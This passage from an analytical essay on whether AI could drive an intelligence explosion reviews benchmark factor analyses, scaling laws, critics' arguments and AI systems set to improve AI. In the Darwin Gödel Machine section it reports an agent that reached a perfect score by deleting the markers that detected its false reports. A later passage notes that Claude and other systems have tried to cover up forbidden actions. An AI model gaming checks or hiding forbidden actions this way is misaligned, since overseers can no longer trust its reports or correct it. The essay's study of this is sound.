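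Studies with more models have usually found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, couldn't get a good fit by sorting their 12 tests into separate abilities, but a general factor combined with a weaker one for specialised knowledge, reading and writing did fit. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) described the results of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks with only one factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five main tests. The research group Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of tests, including video questions and office work, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

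The share of variance in the table is the proportion of the differences between models' scores that a single number per model can account for.

| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variance, main factor | What the next factor separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | Knowledge, reading and writing |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No second factor |
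| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | School mathematics and short programs from harder science and mathematics |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Up to 39 | About half | Long computer tasks from vision and advanced mathematics |

Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%. The studies used different tests and somewhat different methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all four found that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

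There is some evidence that creativity is a second ability, separate from reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, found a common factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains. The figure was still 76.8% after a statistical correction for differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. So models that reason equally well still differ in creativity, and those that are more creative in one domain tend to be more creative in the others. But if the measure of reasoning was imperfect, the corrected scores still partly reflect reasoning, and the two abilities may be less separate than this suggests.

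Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer admits that four models are too few to confirm a change. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variance whatever their scores.

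### One scale for models and tests

A test that every model fails can't distinguish between them, and neither can a test that every model passes. This makes it hard to compare models released years apart, which have often taken no useful tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved the problem by giving every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. They predict a model's score from

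score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score about 12% and GPT-5 about 90%. If the difficulty were 4, both would score under 1%, and it would be hard to tell from the results that GPT-5 was better. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. As long as enough models have been tested on several benchmarks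 each, the overlaps make it possible to place early and late models on the same scale. Epoch AI now publishes an index that uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks.

A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted at repairing software and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and that they assumed one for simplicity.

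The scale doesn't provide the ratios that the proportionality thesis requires. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero. They used the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande. GPT-5's capability is 66% higher than GPT-4's on that scale, but it would be 9% higher if they had set WinoGrande's difficulty at 10. Differences are more meaningful because they don't depend on the zero. The gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-mini is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But differences still depend on which benchmarks are included. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice.

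Ho and colleagues compared the numbers with time horizons to give them a more practical meaning. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. This conversion matches METR's test results well, but may not apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from applying the conversion to models newer than those it was based on. The rest suggests that a model can improve a lot on the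 common scale but much less at the work people want it to do.

### Why a common factor need not have a common cause

Positively correlated tests always produce a common factor. If every pair of *K* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the largest factor, calculated as Krakauer and Epoch AI do it, accounts for a share of

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the variance. Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests that correlate at 0.875 give 90%, which is Krakauer's figure. The 90% therefore summarises how strong the correlations are without explaining them. Thomson's hundred unrelated skills could produce them in people, and in AI there is an even simpler possibility.

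A hypothetical company trains models whose knowledge of medicine depends only on medical data and whose programming ability depends only on programming data. It buys more of both each year because its customers want both. Over four years, its models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in programming and 30, 50, 70 and 90 in medicine. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but if the company stopped buying medical data, its models would stop improving in medicine and keep improving in programming as before.

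Real developers, much like this company, increase compute, the amount of data and the variety of training together, so later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Krakauer points out that this inflates the correlations. He adds that they are also inflated because most models learn from overlapping collections of text and because companies aim at benchmarks they already know. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights, so some of what looked like an ability may have been the size of the model.

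Measurement error tends to have the opposite effect, because noise that differs from one test to the next makes correlations look weaker than they are. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that overall scores contain substantial noise. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that two abilities are unrelated, just as a high one is poor evidence that they have the same source.

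Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. AI has resembled both at different times. AlphaGo could play Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early large language models outdid specialised programs at many language tasks after training only to predict text.

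The second factor in Epoch AI's study is slight evidence for the contingent world. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks that involve using a computer, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the deep world, that work should have improved their mathematics too. But the factor was barely distinguishable from chance, and Epoch AI doesn't put much weight on it.

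An intelligence explosion could still be broad in the contingent world. Developers make AI systems better at medicine by collecting medical data and building medical training tasks, and AI systems could take over that work. The system doing it wouldn't need to be good at medicine, just as Chalmers's designer of happy systems needn't be happy. But the work would have to be repeated for each ability, and some of the data would have to come from laboratories and hospitals. Abilities would rise together only as fast as the slowest supply of data or training tasks allowed.

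### Brilliant at mathematics, unreliable at counting mugs

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of things that most people find easy. Its 544 questions are arranged in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Kelly and colleagues contrast AI's failures on such questions with its formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

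The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family. For the weakest model, the gap between its best and its consistent performance was about 80 percentage points.

Small failure rates matter in long projects. If a piece of research needs 50 elementary steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time, it has a 22% chance of completing them all without a mistake. A system that checks its own work can do better, but only if it detects its mistakes.

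The scores on these questions overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had made a mistake on it in four tries, and only if the mistake would look absurd to a person. The kind of mistake is more informative than the number. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. Extra reasoning therefore improved some abilities much more than others. This is better evidence about causes than a correlation is, because extra reasoning changes one thing about a model and leaves its training alone.

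People often call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes how models learn to predict text. Nothing about that process requires a model to find tasks difficult in the same order as people do. A person who can follow a proof in advanced mathematics can almost certainly count mugs, because people learn to count objects first, but a model may have seen thousands of proofs and very few questions about steam.

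### Whether judgement has improved along with programming

The factor analyses provide little evidence about abilities that are hard to test. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. In a workplace, people may first have to find out what needs doing, and one task often depends on several others. A factor that accounts for 90% of the variance in scores on easily checked tasks could account for much less of the variance in research judgement.

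The difference is especially important now because much of AI models' recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers on problems that a computer can mark. If abilities rise together, this training should also improve a model's choice of research direction, even though nobody can mark that choice quickly.

METR carried out the best direct test in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave recent models much longer tasks than METR had used before, and open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new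 tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, some abilities had continued to improve exponentially.

This is strong evidence that judgement lags behind programming, since METR tested both. It is weaker evidence about whether judgement is improving. METR judged each design as either useful or not, so the number of useful designs would still be zero if the models' designs had gone from hopeless to nearly good enough. To measure any improvement, METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models and score the results on a finer scale.

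*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It mentions that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. But the gap could grow even while both kinds of ability improve, for example if programming became ten times better while research judgement became twice as good. The progress in programming might even have caused the improvement in judgement, with a large gain in one producing a smaller gain in the other.

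Forecasting falls between the two kinds of task. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but events eventually settle it, and developers can collect thousands of old questions with known answers. A new model might therefore forecast better because it has had practice at forecasting, has more recent knowledge or reasons better in general. Only better general reasoning would count as transfer from programming and mathematics.

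Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that no developer could have trained for, and checking whether it follows the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what a model saw in training. A company could avoid this problem by taking two copies of one model, training one further on programming alone, and comparing both on research decisions that neither had practised. If the extra training improved those decisions, the result could not be due to shared data, release date or increased spending.

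Improving AI also takes research judgement, so a lag there could slow self-improvement itself. A system that writes code a hundred times faster, but chooses experiments no better than before, would test many more poor ideas. It could still make progress where experiments need little computing and their success can be measured by a number such as the pretraining loss, because it could try far more of them. It would gain much less where each experiment takes months of computing, or where people can't agree on what a good result would look like.

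## Whether a mind can be improved without being understood

Developers raised all those benchmark scores without an adequate theory of intelligence. Many critics still think that the lack of a theory undermines the case for an intelligence explosion. Put in full, their reasoning is:

1. Nobody has an adequate theory of intelligence.
2. If we have no adequate theory of something, we can't count on improving it whenever we choose.
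3. Therefore, we can't count on improving a mind whenever we choose.

Hardly anyone disputes the first line. Critics usually leave the second unstated, but their conclusion depends on it, and it isn't true of everything. Long before anyone knew about genes, farmers bred cows that gave more milk by noticing how much each cow gave and breeding from the best. Critics therefore need a reason to think that people can't improve minds, as they did milk yields, without understanding them.

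### Brains, worms and surgeons

Ted Chiang writes in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* that many people have an IQ of 130 and a smaller number have an IQ of 160, but none of them has raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100 or made animals more intelligent. If raising intelligence were like solving a set of puzzles, he argues, people should already have solved the easy ones at the low end.

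So intelligence alone doesn't enable anyone to improve a brain. But brains are unusually hard to experiment on. Developers can copy a neural network, alter a million connections in the copy, give both versions the same test and keep the better one, as often as they can afford to, but nobody can do this with a person. We may have failed to improve human brains as much because we can't experiment on them this way as because we don't understand them well enough.

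Chiang also discusses the roundworm *C. elegans*, one of the best-understood organisms in history. Biologists have sequenced its genome, traced the cell divisions that produce each of its 959 body cells, and mapped every connection between its 302 neurons, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 285 million for each of the worm's, and Chiang suspects we will need most of our neurons to understand the worm. If the number of neurons needed grew in proportion to the number being studied, understanding one human brain would take 285 million human brains.

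That is a reason to doubt that we will soon understand ourselves, but it doesn't show that we need to. Chiang knows that some supporters make this reply, and he says they imply that a mind has hidden "intelligence knobs" we could turn without understanding the rest of it. He isn't sure that there are many good candidates, and the most common suggestion he has met is faster hardware. Developers of language models now have better candidates, including the number of weights and the amount of training data, which they can increase without knowing what any particular weight does.

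In his Idle Words talk, Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar argument about surgery. He can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and become the greatest neurosurgeon in history by repeating the procedure. Everything in a brain is connected to everything else, and he thinks the same may be true of AI. For a rapid explosion, an AI would need some feature it could repeatedly optimise to get better at improving itself. But he says a trained neural network has no such feature to adjust, "short of retraining on even more data".

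Cegłowski described neural networks accurately, but the exception he allowed has turned out to be very important, because developers routinely retrain models with better methods as well as more data. A surgeon can't grow a second brain from scratch with a few changes to how it develops. His argument therefore counts against a program that operates on its own mind, but much less against one that helps train a successor.

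### A compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's most detailed example is a program that improves itself, but only once. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer can run. Suppose you have a slow compiler, CompilerZero, which also produces slow programs. You write the source code for a better compiler and use CompilerZero to translate it. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but runs slowly, because CompilerZero made it. You then use CompilerOne to translate the same source code and get CompilerTwo, which both runs fast and produces fast programs.

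The times in this table are invented, on the assumption that the new compiler does a little more work than the old one and that its machine code runs twice as fast.

| Compiler | Made by | Time to compile a large program | Time that program then takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | An older compiler | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| One | Zero | 12 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Two | One | 6 minutes | 5 seconds |
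| Three | Two | 6 minutes | 5 seconds |

CompilerThree is a copy of CompilerTwo. A compiler's output depends on the instructions in its source code, not on its speed. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo follow the same instructions, so they turn the same source code into the same program. Programmers have used this technique since the 1960s, and Chiang says that people, not compilers, have made all the progress since then.

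The example shows that self-improvement can stop after one step, and that a program gains nothing new by repeatedly applying a fixed procedure to itself. Further improvement requires changing the source code, which the compiler can't do. A programmer can do it without a complete theory of compilers, by trying a change, timing the result and keeping the change if it helps. An AI system that could do her job wouldn't be stuck at CompilerTwo, though it might still run out of useful changes.

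Chiang also doubts that anyone can optimise very far for generality. The best optimising compilers are specialised. A compiler for Halide, a language for image processing, can match machine code written by hand because it handles only one kind of program. But Halide lacks the features needed to write a compiler, so its compiler can't compile itself. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they have trouble matching human programmers. For the same reason, Chiang expects general AI to be harder to optimise than programs that play chess or answer *Jeopardy!* clues.

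Language models are a much better test of this because they accept almost any text, and successive models have improved on most benchmarks at once. Nobody has the argument Chiang asks for, that "infinite optimization for generality is possible", but Chalmers's argument requires only a large, finite improvement.

### What no human brain has done

Mind Matters (2018) quotes François Chollet as saying that a single human brain, on its own, can't design an intelligence greater than itself. He called this "a purely empirical statement", because billions of brains have come and gone and none has done it.

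A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of his essay, objected that one could make the same argument against solving any unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had lived and none had built a working aeroplane. That showed that aeroplanes were hard to build with the knowledge and tools available until then, but it gave no reason to think nobody ever would.

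Chollet's claim is narrower than this objection suggests, because it concerns a brain working alone. He thought civilisation as a whole might eventually create superhuman AI, but that such an AI could not develop one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky says this assumes that one system can't get much further with a problem than a whole civilisation has. That is false in general, since Deep Blue beat the best human chess player. Even a single human can sometimes outdo a crowd, as Garry Kasparov did when he won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky also points out that evolution didn't specialise human brains for building AI. A machine could have a larger, faster brain that is specialised for programming.

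These examples refute the general rule, but they don't show that designing AI is like chess. A chess program gets a clear result after every game, while an AI designer may wait months for a result and then disagree with colleagues about what it means. A better answer to Chollet is that the brains he cites worked under conditions that don't apply to AI development. A system that helps design its successor can draw on earlier models, the research literature, many copies of itself and a data centre.

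The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks that science accelerates because scientists use its results to get more results. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Chiang similarly says that civilisation as a whole recursively improves itself, through inventions such as Arabic numerals, which make multiplication easier than Roman ones do. He denies that Arabic numerals make anyone more intelligent. But they do make people better at solving problems, and people invented them without knowing how a brain multiplies.

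### Improvement by selection and measurement

Human intelligence is the clearest case of improvement without understanding. Over a few million years, natural selection turned the brains of our ape-like ancestors into ours. This required no theory of how brains work, because gene variants that helped their owners leave more descendants became more common.

Shulman and Bostrom object to Chalmers's evolutionary argument on the grounds that intelligence may evolve only very rarely. Their objection doesn't help defend the second line of the critics' argument, that improving a mind requires understanding it. Evolution has improved minds without understanding them, and a single case is enough to refute that claim.

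The example of evolution doesn't prove that we can improve minds when we choose. Evolution took millions of years, and it selected for leaving descendants, with intelligence as a by-product. It also works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. Yudkowsky says that no animal has evolved steel bones, or wheels for limbs, because no easy series of small changes leads to them.

Machine learning works in a similar way but much faster. The training program shifts each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, and nobody has to know what any weight contributes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from this "much simpler and less interpretable process".

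Researchers can choose between training methods by comparing their results. For example, they might train two small models that differ only in how the training text was filtered, then adopt whichever method gives the lower loss. They usually have some idea of why a change might work, so the process involves some understanding. But they can find out that a change works before anyone can explain why, and without knowing what intelligence is.

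### What ten times more compute buys

A small experiment is useful only if its result says something about large models. Researchers connect the two with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the losses of models they have already trained. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α),

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute anyone used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* is the rest of the loss when *C* is 1, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks.

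Suppose we measure compute in multiples of a first training run, and fitting the formula gives the invented values *E* = 1.7, *A* = 0.6 and α = 0.15. The first run has a loss of 1.7 + 0.6 = 2.3. With ten times as much compute, the second term becomes 0.6 × 10^(−0.15), or about 0.42, so the loss falls to 2.12. The last column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

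| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | | 10.0% |
| 10 | 2.12 | 0.18 | 11.9% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 14.8% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss that more compute can still remove. Going from 100 to 1,000 units of compute therefore takes a hundred times as much extra compute as going from 1 to 10, but lowers the loss by only about half as much.

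The formula is very useful because researchers can predict the result of the fourth run from the first three before paying for it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They don't need a theory of intelligence to do this, just as sailors could predict tides from past tables without knowing about gravity. But the sailors' tables would fail in a new harbour, and a scaling law can fail if researchers extend it too far or change the method it describes.

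### Gains from better algorithms

A better training method has the same effect on the loss as extra compute. If it halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of size 10 matches what previously took a run of size 20. The Google DeepMind report cited earlier puts such gains at about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues, using their common scale for models and benchmarks, estimate about sixfold, and describe their estimates as higher than previous ones but broadly consistent with them. Better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute in a little over two years at the threefold rate, or in about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

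Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had generally guessed higher. So the improvement came largely from better methods, and less from added computation than many people had supposed. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

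A developer can use a scaling law to predict what ten times more compute will do with a given method, but not when someone will discover a better method. Data from OpenAI show how large the resulting forecast error can be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared 13 OpenAI models on the same private sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Extending the earlier trend by nine months would have given a fall of less than 0.02, while the later trend gives almost 0.12.

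Part of this acceleration could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a file is 1,000, its average loss per token is 1.0 when the file is divided into 1,000 tokens but 1.11 when it is divided into 900. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later progress look more sudden. The tokenization change is less likely to explain a fall that continued from one 2026 model to the next.

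### Better models that nobody can fully explain

People have been able to improve models without matching progress in understanding them. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that for years the team's main aim was to understand these mechanisms fully, by breaking a network into parts that people can interpret and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help with safety within six to eighteen months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

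The change of priorities is strong evidence that nobody fully understood the models while they were improving. It is only weak evidence that full understanding is unattainable, since Lindsey says urgent safety problems were also a reason for the change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so in this respect developers can now see less of how a model works.

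Some researchers think neural networks are easier to understand than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, about 90% of the neuron responses he examined have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. He presents his view as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one divides the categories.

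Even if Cammarata is right, the understanding came after the improvement. He re-examined InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. When he added design changes that researchers had since adopted to improve performance by helping deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Researchers had not intended the changes to have this effect.

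Someone can also know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons produce an answer together. Developers know every connection in their models exactly, as biologists know every connection in *C. elegans*, but neither group can fully explain the resulting behaviour. Chiang's worm is therefore a good comparison for a language model, except that developers have greatly improved language models without being able to fully explain their behaviour.

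### So far, predictably and on demand

Someone who says that people can improve AI without a theory of intelligence may mean only that they have done so until now. This is certainly true, and the 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 is enough to establish it. This progress also refutes the second line of the critics' argument, if that line means that improvement without a theory is impossible or just luck. A method that has worked for seven years gives some reason to expect more progress, though not any particular amount of it.

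Others mean that developers can predict how much better the next model will be. The evidence supports this for the loss, as long as the method stays the same and the extrapolation isn't too long. It gives much less support to predictions of what a model with a given loss can do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

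A lower loss doesn't even guarantee that a finished model is better overall. Kaplan's figures, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, include these OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

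GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores lower than o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. That training takes place after pretraining, so the loss doesn't reflect it. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that a developer could change the loss by training a model or formatting the test differently.

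The most ambitious claim, that developers can produce any improvement they choose on demand, does not fit their record. They come closest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but do much worse elsewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to behave well in every situation and has strong commercial reasons to achieve this, but Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to produce such behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have also tried to cover up actions that people had forbidden. Developers would have stopped this if they could improve models in any respect on demand.

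So the critics' conclusion is correct if it means that nobody can count on improving a mind in any respect they like. But an intelligence explosion requires only improvement in the abilities that AI research depends on, and developers already know how to measure some of those. An AI system could look for better training methods as people do, by trying them and comparing the losses, without a theory of intelligence. Like the farmers, who could breed for milk because they could measure it, the system would have difficulty improving what it couldn't measure.

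## What AI systems have done when set to improve AI

AI companies and academic researchers have already set AI systems to work on improving AI. Some systems rewrote their own code, some made the training of other models faster, and some tried to carry out whole research projects. What these attempts say about an intelligence explosion depends on what got better, which might be:

1. a score on a task, as when an agent changes its own instructions and then repairs more software bugs;
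2. a tool that AI researchers use, such as the code that trains a small model;
3. a successor model that an AI system helped to build;
4. the ability to improve AI, so that the new system gets more out of the same research job than the old one did.

Only a gain in the ability to improve AI is recursive in the full sense. The roadmap *What Improves, Who Drives It* expresses this in symbols:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ).

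*X*ₖ is whatever the *k*th round of work changes, and Φₖ is feedback, such as test results. *I*ₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the good ones. An improver that never changes could make *X* better repeatedly, but the process is recursive only if *X* includes the improver, so that a better improver makes the next round of changes.

It is hard to tell whether AI agents are getting better at improving other models. Suppose an agent spends $1,000 on computing and raises a small model's test score from 40 to 50. Its successor spends the same amount and raises the score from 50 to 55. The successor may still be better at improving models, since the second gain could have been much harder. To find out, researchers would have to give it the original model and see whether it raised the score past 50. They would also need to show that AI was responsible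 for the difference between the two agents. If people did all the work on the successor, its greater ability would not be an example of AI improving itself.

### From proofs to tests

In 2003, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which changes itself only when it can prove the change useful. While the machine does its ordinary work, part of its program searches for a proof that some rewrite would bring more reward than continuing the search. The machine can rewrite this part in the same way, and so improve its own ability to improve. As long as its axioms are true, every rewrite it makes has a higher expected reward than continuing the search.

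Hardly any useful change comes with such a proof. To prove that new instructions would help a language model repair more software, someone would need axioms that describe the model and all the software it will be given. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. A Gödel machine avoids this problem by rejecting any change it can't prove useful, which could mean nearly every change.

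In 2025 a group at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine. It still rewrites its own code, but it replaces the proof with a test. The code in question is the program around a language model that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. The model's weights stay the same throughout. The system starts with an archive containing one simple programming agent and repeats these steps:

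1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and agents that have produced few offspring.
2. That agent studies records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a change to its code.
3. The agent makes the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the benchmark, and joins the archive with its score if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a much better change possible later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and began writing several repairs and choosing between them.

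The developers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the rewriting never got better, and scores rose less. This is evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, though only on a small scale. It is also easy to explain, because rewriting an agent is programming, which the benchmark also tests. An agent that gets better at the benchmark will probably get better at rewriting itself. That wouldn't follow if the job were to train a new language model, which takes other skills and far more computing.

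People had also written the procedure for choosing and testing agents, and the agents couldn't change it. Zhang and colleagues stress that the system depends on outside benchmarks to keep improving. An agent can learn to satisfy the test without doing what its designers want. In one side experiment, the developers asked for an agent that would stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the developers used to detect false reports.

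Systems without an outside test do worse. Zhang and colleagues report that Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds. Models that try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often make their answers worse.

Later systems distinguish how well an agent performs from how well it produces better agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do. If agent A scores 50% but its descendants average 48%, while agent B scores 45% and its descendants average 55%, B is the better one to build on. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 is perhaps the most ambitious successor, because it changes the tests along with the agents. This could let agents keep improving after they have mastered the original tests, but scores could also rise just because the tests got easier. The system therefore holds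 the tests fixed for a period at a time and changes them only between periods. Zhang and colleagues still place virtually all current systems below what they call strong recursive self-improvement, and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

### Claude's work at Anthropic

AI companies use their models to help build successors, which is closer to what Good had in mind. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

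These figures are better evidence of how much people use Claude than of how much it helps them. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of the company's researchers was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

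Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

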